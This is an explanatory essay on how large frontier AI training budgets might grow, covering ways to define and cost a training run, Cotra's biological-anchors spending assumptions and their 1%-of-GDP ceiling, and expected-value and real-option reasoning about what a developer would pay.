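# Willingness to spend on frontier AI training: how large budgets might grow and what sets the ceiling

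## What counts as spending on a training run

Willingness to spend on AI training is the most that a company, government or other actor would pay to train one AI model, given what it believes the model will achieve. During training, a developer runs vast amounts of data through a model and adjusts it until it performs well. For frontier models, the most capable of their day, this takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The cost has risen so fast that people who forecast AI progress treat the size of the budget as a separate question.

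Their interest comes down to a multiplication. Researchers measure a training run by its compute, which they count in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer), and the compute that a developer can afford is:

*training compute in FLOP = dollars × FLOP per dollar*

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the economy and society would be at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. To predict when someone could train it, a forecaster can estimate how much compute the training requires, then when anyone will be able to buy that much. The amount a developer can buy depends on its budget and on FLOP per dollar, the price-performance of the hardware. Better algorithms reduce the compute required. If a new method reaches the same result with half the FLOP, a training run that would have cost $200 million costs $100 million.

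In *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, gives two reasons for studying training costs: economic factors partly determine how fast AI progresses, and budgets limit which actors can build transformative AI at all.

Training compute equals spending multiplied by price-performance (compute per dollar), so the growth rates of spending and price-performance in orders of magnitude (OOM, or factors of ten) add up to that of compute. In data up to 2022, training compute grew by 0.7 OOM a year and price-performance by 0.12, which implies that spending grew by a little under 0.6. Epoch AI estimated spending growth of 0.51 OOM a year from the costs of individual systems.

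A chip's speed is a poor proxy for its price-performance, though. According to a later analysis by Epoch AI, compute has grown since 2018 because each year chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and runs lasted 1.53 times as long. More chips and longer runs cost more, but so do faster chips. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) lists Nvidia's P100 at $5,699 on its release in 2016 and the A100 at $15,000 in 2020. The A100 did about 16 times as many operations per second for about 2.6 times the price, so a dollar bought roughly six times as much computing.

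### Four sums under one name

Reporters, companies and forecasters all talk about "AI spending", and they can mean at least four different things by it.

The narrowest definition counts only the cost of the final training run, the one computation that produces a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, include both pre-training, the main pass through the data, and post-training, the further adjustment that follows. They exclude what a developer spends beforehand on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that are never released. R&D compute spending is the total of all these costs, including final runs, over a year. Final runs made up a minority of that total at all three companies they examined.

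Yearly compute spending is a still broader measure because it includes inference, the computing that answers users' requests. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, a total of just under $7 billion. Press reports gave $3 billion for training, plus $1 billion for research compute that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI had to guess how many years, and it assumed two, so it counted $2 billion for research compute. The inference figure presumably omits what Microsoft paid to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

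OpenAI spent that money renting machines from cloud companies. Buying the machines falls under the fourth sum, capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on lasting assets such as chips and buildings, counted when the buyer spends it. Most of it comes from hyperscalers, the few companies that build and run the largest data centres. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* reports that Reuters expected Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to invest more than 7,300 billion Swedish kronor (roughly $700 billion) in 2026. Those assets will work for years and also serve cloud customers, search and the companies' other products, so total capex is far larger than the cost of training.

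Spending on final training runs can fall even as a company's total spending on R&D compute rises. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while the company's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Company accounts seldom show forecasters what it cost to train a particular model. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published a prospectus in 2026 ahead of selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* cites the prospectus as reporting $8.95 billion in compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion for serving customers. After allowing for free use of Claude, the outlet estimated that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Outsiders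 can't work out from these figures what any one model cost. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* does list the allocation of compute among the quantities the company wants the public to be able to follow.

Estimates of a whole company's compute spending from press reports have been reasonably accurate. Epoch AI had estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D and $2.7 billion on compute for inference in 2025, or $6.8 billion in total. The company's own total for compute and infrastructure was $7.33 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).

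Differences in the time period a figure covers cause as much trouble as differences in what it counts. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or almost $40 billion "annualized", which is the quarterly figure multiplied by four. For calendar 2026 to reach that total, the fourth quarter would have to come to about $21 billion. Tom's Hardware added up roughly $800 billion of Anthropic's contracts for computing capacity, but they run as far as 2036. The Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI capex, cited by Buntz (2026) in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, covers six years of spending across the whole industry, including compute and power.

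### Two ways to cost a run

A developer that owns its chips never receives a bill for one training run, so analysts have to construct one. The usual way is to charge the run with an amortised cost: the part of the hardware's purchase price that matches the share of its useful life the run takes up. Electricity comes on top. The simplest version, which Epoch AI sets out, is:

*hardware cost = (training time ÷ useful life) × number of chips × price per chip*

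*energy cost = training time × number of chips × power per chip × price of electricity*

The other way is to ask what the same chips would have cost to rent:

*rental cost = training time × number of chips × rental price per chip-hour*

Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips. Each chip costs $30,000, including its share of servers and cables, and lasts three years. The hardware costs $300 million to buy. Ninety days is about a twelfth of three years, so the run's share of that is $25 million. If each chip draws one kilowatt, including cooling, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds about $2 million, for an amortised total of $27 million. Renting the chips at $2.50 an hour would cost $54 million for the run's 21.6 million chip-hours.

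The same run therefore costs $300 million if we count the purchase price of the hardware, $54 million at rental prices, or $27 million amortised. This spread is realistic. Cottier and colleagues estimated an amortised cost of $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, on hardware that cost $800 million to acquire, and across their models the rental method gave results about twice as high as the amortised one. Rental estimates are higher because list prices include the cloud company's profit, while large developers tend to own their chips or negotiate lower private rates. Cottier and colleagues prefer amortised cost for studying the economics of developing models over a long period. The purchase price is a better guide to how much capital a newcomer must raise.

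The hardware cost of a training run depends heavily on how fast the chips lose value. Epoch AI's 2023 report assumed that developers replace chips after two years, which would raise the hardware share in the example to $37 million. Cottier and colleagues instead assume that a chip's value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, matching the rate at which newer chips improve, so it keeps about 72% of its value after one year. They count the value lost during the run as the run's hardware cost. For a short run on new chips, the result is close to what a three-year chip life would give.

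Often the number of chips and the length of the run are secret, but outsiders can estimate the FLOP. Then the chip-hours follow from the hardware's speed:

*chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)*

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Denain and Wu use this approach, with utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Applying the formula in reverse to the invented example, with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, gives about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar of rent and twice as many per dollar of amortised cost. A forecaster who takes the budget from one method and the price-performance from the other will therefore be off by a factor of two.

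The inputs to such cost estimates are also rough. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying all the low values gives about $130 million, and multiplying all the high ones gives about $1.2 billion. The likely range is narrower, since the inputs are unlikely to all err in the same direction, but it is still too wide to justify quoting the cost to two significant digits.

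Rental prices also change. The podcaster Dwarkesh wrote in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (July 2026) that spot prices had risen by more than 40% since February, and that Google was reportedly paying SpaceX about twice the spot price for a block of 110,000 chips. When rents rise this much, a developer may spend more on a training run without getting more FLOP.

Neither method includes salaries. For the four models where Cottier and colleagues did count them, research staff pay, including equity, made up 29–49% of the full development cost. Forecasts of training budgets nearly always cover only computing.

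### Starting cost, growth rate, ceiling

Once cost is defined, a spending forecast needs three parameters: what the most expensive run costs in some starting year, how fast that cost grows, and the ceiling the forecaster puts on it.

*cost after t years = starting cost × (yearly growth factor)^t, up to the ceiling*

Many forecasters state the ceiling as a share of GDP, in which case it rises with the economy. For a fixed ceiling, the waiting time is:

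*years to the ceiling = log10(ceiling ÷ starting cost) ÷ growth in OOM per year*

In a 2023 report, Epoch AI estimated when the cost of a training run would pass $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP in 2021. The 1% threshold came from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. Epoch AI's best guess was that the cost would start at $380 million in 2025 and grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. The threshold is 613 times the starting cost, or 2.8 orders of magnitude, so at that rate the cost would reach it in about 14 years, around 2039. Epoch AI's own estimate was 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062.

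The same report also extrapolated naively from the most expensive system in its data, which cost only $3.27 million, with growth of 0.49 OOM a year. That projection starts more than a hundred times lower and still reaches the same spending level in 2032. When spending has to grow this much, the growth rate affects the date more than the starting cost does. But at 0.2 OOM a year, a tenfold error in the starting cost shifts the date by five years, and using a developer's yearly R&D compute spending instead of the cost of one run can produce an error of about that size.

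Sources quote growth rates as a yearly factor, as orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, or as a doubling time. A yearly factor of *f* equals log10 *f* OOM per year, and the doubling time in months is about 3.6 (12 × log10 2) divided by the OOM per year.

| Yearly factor | OOM per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41x | 0.15 | 2 years | 6.6 years |
| 1.58x | 0.20 | 18 months | 5 years |
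| 2.4x | 0.38 | 9.5 months | 2.6 years |
| 3x | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |
| 4x | 0.60 | 6 months | 1.7 years |

Cottier and colleagues measured 2.4x growth in the amortised cost of final training runs. The growth rates You gives, 4x for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI, are for each company's whole yearly compute spending, so the gap between 2.4x and 4x does not by itself mean that growth in training costs has sped up.

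### Who the spenders are

The companies that train frontier models mostly use hardware they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes, while Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use their parent companies' hardware. Even as a renter, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

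Anthropic has begun to procure chips from suppliers such as Broadcom and install them in rented data centres, which will make its business more capital-intensive, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Where it buys the chips outright, spending that used to appear as monthly cloud fees becomes upfront capital expenditure.

Venture capital firms, sovereign wealth funds and large technology companies have backed the AI race so far, according to The Korea Times. Lenders have joined them. TheZvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has outstanding bonds rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. Governments contribute through the sovereign wealth funds, and Cottier and colleagues count government institutions among the few bodies that can afford to pay for frontier training directly.

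Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and, along with Microsoft, sell it computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. A dollar Amazon invests in Anthropic can return to Amazon as a cloud fee and help pay for the next data centre. Adding Amazon's capex to Anthropic's compute spending therefore counts some of the same chips twice.

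## The GDP-share forecast: $1 billion in 2025, rising to 1% of GDP

Epoch AI took its 1% threshold from an older forecast, which has its own starting cost and growth rate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, asked its senior researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra (2020) presented her answer, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* ("TAI" means transformative AI), as a work in progress open to comments. The project grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, one of whom, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic.

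In a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Cotra said she used the date when somebody could afford the training run as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. Transformative AI could arrive earlier, for instance if several specialised models together had the same effect, or later, if developers lacked the right data. Her estimate of the compute required spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

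In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky considers a model ten times the size of a human brain, trained on tasks that each take days, weeks or months of thought. In 2021 that training would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cheaper hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets would together have to make it affordable. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra put most of her effort into the compute requirement and relatively little into the budgets.

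### Cotra's inputs

In Cotra's forecast, the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, or $300 million on a more conservative view. The cost doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. After that, it grows only as fast as GDP, which she assumed would grow 3% a year, close to the US average of recent decades.

The sums are in 2020 dollars and cover only the computing for the final training run. Cotra counts a run when a developer completes it, which may be long before anyone publishes the result.

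The comparison *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes much of her reasoning at length. Hadshar wrote it with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, a forecasting tournament, in 2022.

Cotra reached the $1 billion figure by extrapolating. She guessed that by 2020 some company had trained an unreleased model with two to eight times the compute of AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II. That would have cost $2–8 million. If spending started at $2 million in mid-2020 and doubled every six months, it would reach about $1 billion at the start of 2025. Cotra thought this pace was consistent with recent growth and with the resources of companies like Google.

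She also made two shorter-term predictions, which don't quite follow the same trend. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. Going from $80 million to $1 billion takes only 3.6 more doublings, or one every ten months over three years. So if her shorter-term predictions were right, growth could slow after 2021 and spending would still reach $1 billion in 2025.

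For the conservative figure, Cotra thought there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to pay for runs of a few hundred million dollars, even if they had only promising research and a little added value to show so far. A $1 billion run was harder to imagine. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that OpenAI's founders had started the entire company with that much. Hadshar noted that as late as 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run so far was still less than a tenth of Cotra's figure for 2025.

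### From a company's cash to a two-year doubling

For the years after 2025, Cotra stopped extrapolating and made a conditional forecast. She asked how much more a company would be willing and able to spend by 2040 if it had already spent $1 billion on one training run and saw a chance of training transformative AI.

At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon had more than $50 billion each, so Cotra reasoned that a handful of executives could commit tens of billions to a project fairly quickly. Large technology companies had market values of around ten times their cash, close to $1 trillion, and she thought a company might borrow 10–50% of its market value, or $100–500 billion, for a project of this kind. She also expected these companies to make up a growing share of the economy if AI kept improving. Based on this, she guessed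 that one company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the project by about 2040.

Only part of that money would go to the final training run. Cotra guessed that the whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, would cost two to ten times as much as the computing for that run. She settled on $100 billion for the run in 2040, up from $1 billion in 2025, which means spending would double about every two years.

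The doubling time of "about" two years is rounded. A hundredfold increase over 15 years takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years, nearly. Doubling exactly every two years would put the cost at $181 billion in 2040.

The guesses behind the $100 billion allow a much wider range than that. Adding $50–100 billion in cash to $100–500 billion in loans gives a project budget of $150–600 billion. If the project costs ten times as much as the final run, the low end leaves $15 billion for the run, and if it costs twice as much, the high end leaves $300 billion. The doubling time is 3.8 years in the first case and 1.8 years in the second. Both figures assume that companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft stay at their 2019 size until 2040. Allowing for their growth would shift the whole range towards faster doubling. The model nevertheless uses a single doubling time of two years.

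Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it represents core variables, such as hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency, as fixed values instead of distributions. The same criticism applies to the doubling time of spending, which the model also fixes.

Cotra derived the growth rate from corporate balance sheets, without using GDP. The ceiling of 1% of GDP is based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which governments paid for. If GDP grew 3% a year from $24 trillion in 2025, it would be about $37 trillion in 2040, and a $100 billion training run would take up 0.27% of it. Cotra's argument about what a company could raise therefore supports spending only up to about a quarter of the ceiling. For spending to reach the ceiling at the same pace, companies would have to keep growing,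 or a government would have to help.

### Why some summaries give 2.5 years

Astral Codex Ten reports Cotra's doubling time as two years, while Hadshar lists it as 2.5. They differ because Cotra derived two years only for the period from 2025 to 2040, and assumed that the doubling time would lengthen as spending approached the ceiling, until spending grew only as fast as GDP. A single doubling time for the whole path must therefore be longer than two years.

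Hadshar says that 2.5 years is a point estimate in Cotra's model, and that Cotra, who reviewed the comparison, agreed that reading it as the doubling time from 2025 onwards made sense. The figure is easy to misread because the model labels that input as the doubling time at the *start* of the period, and because Cotra separately used 2.5 years as the time in which the price of computing halves.

A constant doubling time of 2.5 years would give $64 billion in 2040, well below the $100 billion Cotra derived, while a doubling time of two years would give well above it. The choice between them also shifts when spending reaches the ceiling of 1% of GDP by about five years.

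### When spending meets the ceiling

Because Cotra's ceiling rises with GDP, the waiting time depends on how much faster spending grows than the economy:

*years to the ceiling = log10(ceiling in 2025 ÷ starting cost) ÷ (spending growth − GDP growth, both in OOM per year)*

With GDP near $24 trillion in 2025, the ceiling of 1% of GDP starts at $240 billion, which is 240 times the starting cost of $1 billion, or 2.38 orders of magnitude (OOM) higher. If spending doubles every two years, it grows by 0.151 OOM a year, while GDP grows by 0.013 OOM a year. The gap closes by 0.138 OOM a year, so spending reaches the ceiling after a little over 17 years, in about 2042, when 1% of GDP is around $400 billion.

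If spending tripled every year, it would reach the ceiling in 2030, at about $280 billion. In the table, only one input changes at a time, and the others stay at Cotra's values. All rows assume a hard cap, with spending growing at a constant rate until it reaches the ceiling.

| Change | Year spending meets the ceiling | Cost of the run then |
|---|---|---|
| None (Cotra's inputs) | 2042 | $400 billion |
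| Start at $300 million | 2046 | $450 billion |
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 2047 | $460 billion |
| Tripling every year | 2030 | $280 billion |
| Ceiling of 3% of GDP | 2046 | $1.3 trillion |

As in Epoch AI's forecast, the date when spending reaches the ceiling depends mostly on the growth rate. Tripling the ceiling adds only 1.6 doublings, which take a little over three years at Cotra's pace. (The table shows closer to three and a half because GDP keeps growing in the meantime.) If spending triples every year, tripling the ceiling adds only one year. Someone who thinks 1% is far too low or too high can therefore still accept most of Cotra's path up to the early 2040s, as long as they accept the two-year doubling.

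Hadshar's comparison supports this. When the tournament's forecasts replaced Cotra's inputs, the doubling time of spending changed the estimated date of transformative AI more than any other input did.

Once spending reaches the ceiling of 1% of GDP, every later budget is proportional to that ceiling. Growth in spending drops from 41% a year to 3%, so spending doubles every 23 years instead of every two. The cost of the largest training run would pass $1 trillion in about 2073 and reach about $2.2 trillion by the end of the century. This fits Karnofsky's description of Cotra's projection, in which AI developers eventually become able to spend "$1 trillion and beyond".

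In Cotra's 2020 inputs, a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and this amount doubles every 2.5 years. A $1 billion run in 2025 would then use 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and a $400 billion run in 2042 about 2 × 10^31. Bigger budgets supply 2.6 OOM of that 4.7 OOM increase, and cheaper hardware supplies 2.1. Cotra told Filan that her central estimates for a model of roughly brain size run from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP with the methods of 2020, so the 2042 run, at the spending ceiling, would only just reach the bottom of that range. The ceiling mainly affects her forecast by limiting spending, the fastest-growing term. Larger budgets add only another 0.7 OOM from 2042 to 2100, so any further progress has to come almost entirely from hardware and algorithms.

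A hard cap also makes the slowdown look more abrupt than Cotra intended. With a gradual slowdown, spending approaches the ceiling without touching it, so the arrival date depends on how close to the ceiling counts as reaching it. The year 2042 is best read as the earliest date her inputs allow. Taking her $100 billion for 2040 literally and doubling it every two years gives 2044.

The exact size of the economy hardly affects when spending reaches 1% of GDP. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts 0.8% of US GDP at about $244 billion a year, so 1% is roughly $305 billion. Using that as the 2025 ceiling moves the date back by less than a year.

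Epoch AI's best guess of 2040 is only partly independent support for Cotra's date, because it uses her threshold. Epoch AI held that threshold at its 2021 value, which makes the date earlier, and said it was highly uncertain about the true limits to spending. Its estimate had been 2036, based on spending of $200 million in 2025 and growth of 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, before it adjusted those inputs to reflect a more cautious overall view.

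### National GDP or world product

A reader of Cotra's draft questioned why one country's GDP should limit a multinational company's spending, and suggested tying the ceiling to world output instead. He argued that companies such as Alphabet sell nearly everywhere, so their fortunes may depend more on the world economy than on that of the United States. He estimated that the change would raise the ceiling by two or three doublings at most, which is four to six years of growth at Cotra's pace.

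He mainly expected corporations to become more powerful and less attached to any one country. He also saw signs that the world economy might split, with Baidu dominant in China and Alphabet dominant everywhere else. Even then, he thought the ceiling should be about four times Cotra's.

Cotra replied that she had considered using world product, but each time she wanted to lower the percentage, because she expected people to coordinate less well across the world than within a nation or something of similar size. She chose GDP because it has more reference points, since most of the large projects that could serve as precedents were national.

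Her answer narrows the dispute, because if world product is four times US GDP, 0.25% of world product is the same sum as 1% of US GDP. The reader's proposal changes the forecast only if the percentage stays at 1%. Then the ceiling starts at $960 billion in 2025, and spending reaches it in about 2047, at $1.8 trillion, instead of in 2042. Budgets before 2042 stay the same. If spending instead tripled every year, the higher ceiling would delay the date when spending reaches it by little more than a year.

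The reader raised a second difference between companies and governments. A company has no army or pension system to support, so it could put a much larger share of its resources into transformative AI than a state can, but it has far fewer resources than the state's whole economy. He guessed that the two effects would roughly cancel and leave about 1% of GDP for such a project. This is still a guess, but it is a better defence of Cotra's number than her remark about reference points because it gives a reason why a company and a state might end up in the same place.

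Cotra was not committed to using a share of GDP and described an alternative. One could estimate the economic gain from a transformative model, the part of that gain the company training it could keep, and the size of the leading company over time, then work out how much a rational company should invest. The reader expected some of the spending to be "irrational" by this standard. Microsoft's profits made one of its owners rich, and he spent much of his fortune on global development, which did nothing for Microsoft. An owner might similarly spend more on AI than the expected return would justify. Cotra thought companies were more likely to spend too little, because transformative AI could be more profitable than anything before it and a company might be unable to raise as much capital as the opportunity justified.

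On this last point, Cotra's argument seems stronger to me for budgets near the ceiling, because hardly anyone can overpay for a $400 billion run, though a wealthy owner can easily overpay for a $1 billion one.

### The 2022 revision

In August 2022, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. But she now thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was "a little less likely" than when she wrote the report, because share prices had fallen, especially those of technology companies. Hadshar, who quotes the passage, still lists $1 billion as Cotra's figure for 2025, so Cotra had become less confident in her estimate but had not replaced it.

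Her correction to hardware prices was far larger. In 2020 she had used the rental price of Nvidia's V100, an ageing chip. The A100, which came out late that year, did two to three times as much computing per dollar. Large companies also paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together these changes raised her estimate for 2025 from 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar to 3.8 × 10^18.

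A dollar therefore bought nearly ten times as much compute as in the original forecast, equivalent to six and a half years of spending growth at her two-year doubling time. Even the conservative $300 million run would now use more than 10^27 FLOP, almost three times as much as the $1 billion run in her 2020 version, so her doubts about the budget matter little by comparison.

Cotra wrote in 2020 that she did not try to model outside events that might halt the normal progress of AI research. In the discussion of the update, a reader argued that regulation could be such an event, because governments can control chip factories fairly easily. He added that a 20-year delay would make every date in the forecast look wrong. Other readers doubted that governments would act in time. The spending forecast also does not account for regulation that stops a company from spending money it has and wants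 to spend.

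## How belief in success sets the budget

Like regulation, doubt that a training run will work can keep a company from spending money it has. In their interview, Filan told Cotra that he might pay a billion dollars for human-level AI, but not for a run that he expected to fall short of it. Cotra replied that her spending figures were "a little bit ambiguous" on this point. She had in mind people who believe they have "a good shot" at an extraordinary system but aren't sure of getting one. She did not say what probability she meant by "a good shot".

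### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

Cotra's conditional forecast of $100 billion for 2040 therefore holds only if some company sees such a chance. An unconditional forecast describes what developers will spend, whatever they turn out to believe, and the two are related like this:

*expected spending = P(belief) × spending with belief + (1 − P(belief)) × spending without it*

Suppose there is a 40% probability that by 2040 the leaders of some rich company believe they have a good chance of success and spend $100 billion on a training run, and that otherwise the largest run costs $5 billion. Expected spending on the largest run is then $43 billion, but the median is $5 billion because the $100 billion run is less likely than not. A forecast of $100 billion would be 2.3 times the mean and 20 times the median.

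Hadshar made this objection in personal remarks on the tournament comparison. She thought that assuming a transparent incentive to build a transformative model gave an upper bound on spending, not a median. Partly for that reason, she lengthened the doubling time of spending from 2.5 years to three. She started from $650 million in 2025, halfway between Cotra's two estimates, and her inputs give about $21 billion for 2040. Hadshar is right that the assumption makes the median too high, but "upper bound" is a little too strong, since Cotra's own assumptions allow anything from $15 billion to $300 billion, and a company might spend heavily on AI for ordinary commercial reasons.

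The same confusion affects comparisons between forecasters. Forecasters in the tournament estimated what the largest AI experiment would cost, with no condition attached. Hadshar reports that the median estimate from superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, was $35 million for 2024, doubling every 8.4 years until 2050. That comes to about $300 million in 2050, compared with hundreds of billions on Cotra's path. The superforecasters also gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070. Their answers don't show whether they disagreed with Cotra about what a company would pay for a good chance of building it, or thought no company would ever have such a chance.

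The main reply to Hadshar is that belief in success can grow. Some of the tournament's forecasters expected more money to flow into AI as it created more value. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly attributes the past growth of R&D budgets to developers who keep paying for more data and computing power because adding them has reliably improved the models.

A few successful models can quickly raise a developer's confidence that larger models will lead to transformative AI. For example, a developer might start out thinking there is a 10% chance of this, and that each new model is twice as likely to meet expectations if it is true as if it is false. The developer's estimate would rise to 18% after one success, 31% after two, 47% after three and 64% after four. Disappointing models would lower it again.

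Another reason not to discount Cotra's figure too heavily is that predicting when transformative AI will arrive requires knowing what developers will believe if the training run would in fact work. In that case, smaller models will probably have done impressive things already, and belief in success will be more common than it is across all scenarios. Cotra told Filan that a better version of her forecast would account for how things would look to the people deciding whether to spend a trillion dollars if that amount were enough.

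To continue the example, suppose the 40% chance of belief averages 80% in futures where the run would work and 23% in futures where it wouldn't. Expected spending in futures where the run would work is then $81 billion, much closer to Cotra's $100 billion than to the overall average of $43 billion.

### What success would be worth to the company

Cotra suggested how one might calculate a rational budget but did not do it. In its simplest form the calculation has three inputs:

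*expected payoff = total surplus × share the company captures × probability of success*

The result is the most that a company should pay for the whole project if it cares only about the average outcome.

Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times as fast, so that the world economy doubles in 2.5 years instead of 25. If world product is four times US GDP, or $96 trillion, it would grow by 32% in the first year instead of about 3%. The extra output would be worth $28 trillion, which somewhat overstates the surplus because part of the output is needed to cover the machines and energy that produce it.

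The share of the gain that one company can keep is harder to estimate. The economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj consider whether a company can control the knowledge it creates, and whether rivals need infrastructure or skills that established companies can withhold. They don't expect patents and secrecy to keep rivals out for long, but they expect control over infrastructure to concentrate the market. Such control matters a good deal for transformative AI because, in Epoch AI's description of Cotra's definition, its effect would come from running many copies of one model. A company that owns data centres could capture more of the gain than one that rents them, and so justify a larger training budget for the same model.

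The table uses the $28 trillion surplus and three assumed shares.

| Share captured | 1% chance of success | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.8 billion | $28 billion | $140 billion |
| 5% | $14 billion | $140 billion | $700 billion |
| 20% | $56 billion | $560 billion | $2.8 trillion |

Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the payoff, so the input with the widest plausible range matters most. In the table, the probability of success varies by a factor of 50 and the share captured by a factor of 20. The third input, the surplus, depends on how long the company stays ahead. A three-year lead would produce about $210 trillion in extra output, 7.5 times as much as a one-year lead. For short leads, then, belief in success affects the payoff most. With a ten-year lead, the surplus would matter most because the extra output would pass $4,000 trillion, but a company that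 expects its secrets to leak can hardly count on staying ahead that long.

These sums have to cover the whole project, which Cotra guessed costs two to ten times as much as its final training run. A $100 billion run would therefore mean a project costing $200 billion to $1 trillion. At a 5% share, a company would need to believe it had a 14% chance of success to justify the cheaper project and a 71% chance to justify the more expensive one, and "a good shot" could describe either chance.

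A company should increase its budget only if the extra spending adds more to the expected payoff than it costs. Suppose a $50 billion project has an 8% chance of success, a $100 billion project has a 10% chance, and success is worth $1.4 trillion to the company. The larger project's expected payoff is $140 billion, which exceeds its cost. But its second $50 billion adds only two percentage points, worth $28 billion, so the company does better with the smaller project. *AI for AI* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of power supply for data centres, where investment depends on the value of the next increment of capacity rather than the value of the whole portfolio. Cotra likewise wanted to know what companies would expect from spending *extra* dollars.

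### Paying for one run at a time

A developer can be confident in its research programme and still expect the next run to fail. If each of ten runs has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%. If all ten could fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in the whole approach, the chance might be little better than 5%. A chief executive's prediction that transformative AI will arrive within a decade is therefore weak evidence of what the company would pay for this year's run.

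Training runs that fall short of transformative AI still produce models that the company can sell. If a $10 billion model earns $8 billion from ordinary customers after the cost of serving them, the company is risking only $2 billion on the chance of transformative AI. With $1.4 trillion at stake, a chance of about one in 700 is enough to justify that risk, compared with one in 140 if the model earned nothing.

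A training run also produces information, which can justify a programme that no one would fund if they had to commit the whole budget at the start. Economists call the right to invest later, once more is known, a real option. Suppose a company can train a $10 billion model now and a $150 billion model afterwards. It thinks the larger model has a 10% chance of being transformative, which would be worth $1.4 trillion. If it had to commit to both models at the start, it would spend $160 billion for an expected payoff of $140 billion, an expected loss of $20 billion.

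Now suppose the company decides whether to train the large model after seeing how the small one performs. The small model has a 90% chance of doing well if the approach works and a 20% chance if it doesn't.

- The small model does well 27% of the time. Belief then rises from 10% to one third, and the large model has an expected payoff of $467 billion against a cost of $150 billion.
- It does badly 73% of the time. Belief falls to 1.4%, the expected payoff falls to $19 billion, and the company stops.

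The second stage is worth $86 billion on average, so after paying $10 billion for the first, the company comes out about $76 billion ahead. A 10% chance of success is therefore easily enough to justify a $10 billion run, even though it was too low to justify a $160 billion commitment.

Under staged spending, budgets grow unevenly. One good result more than triples what the company would pay for the large run, and one bad result reduces it to almost nothing. Cotra's constant doubling time smooths over such jumps, but a sudden change of belief matters most for the near future. She told Filan that raising the starting budget from $1 billion to $100 billion would raise her probability of transformative AI within five years from 3% to 10%. Shortening the doubling time from 2.5 years to one would raise her probability for 2036 only from 20% to 25%.

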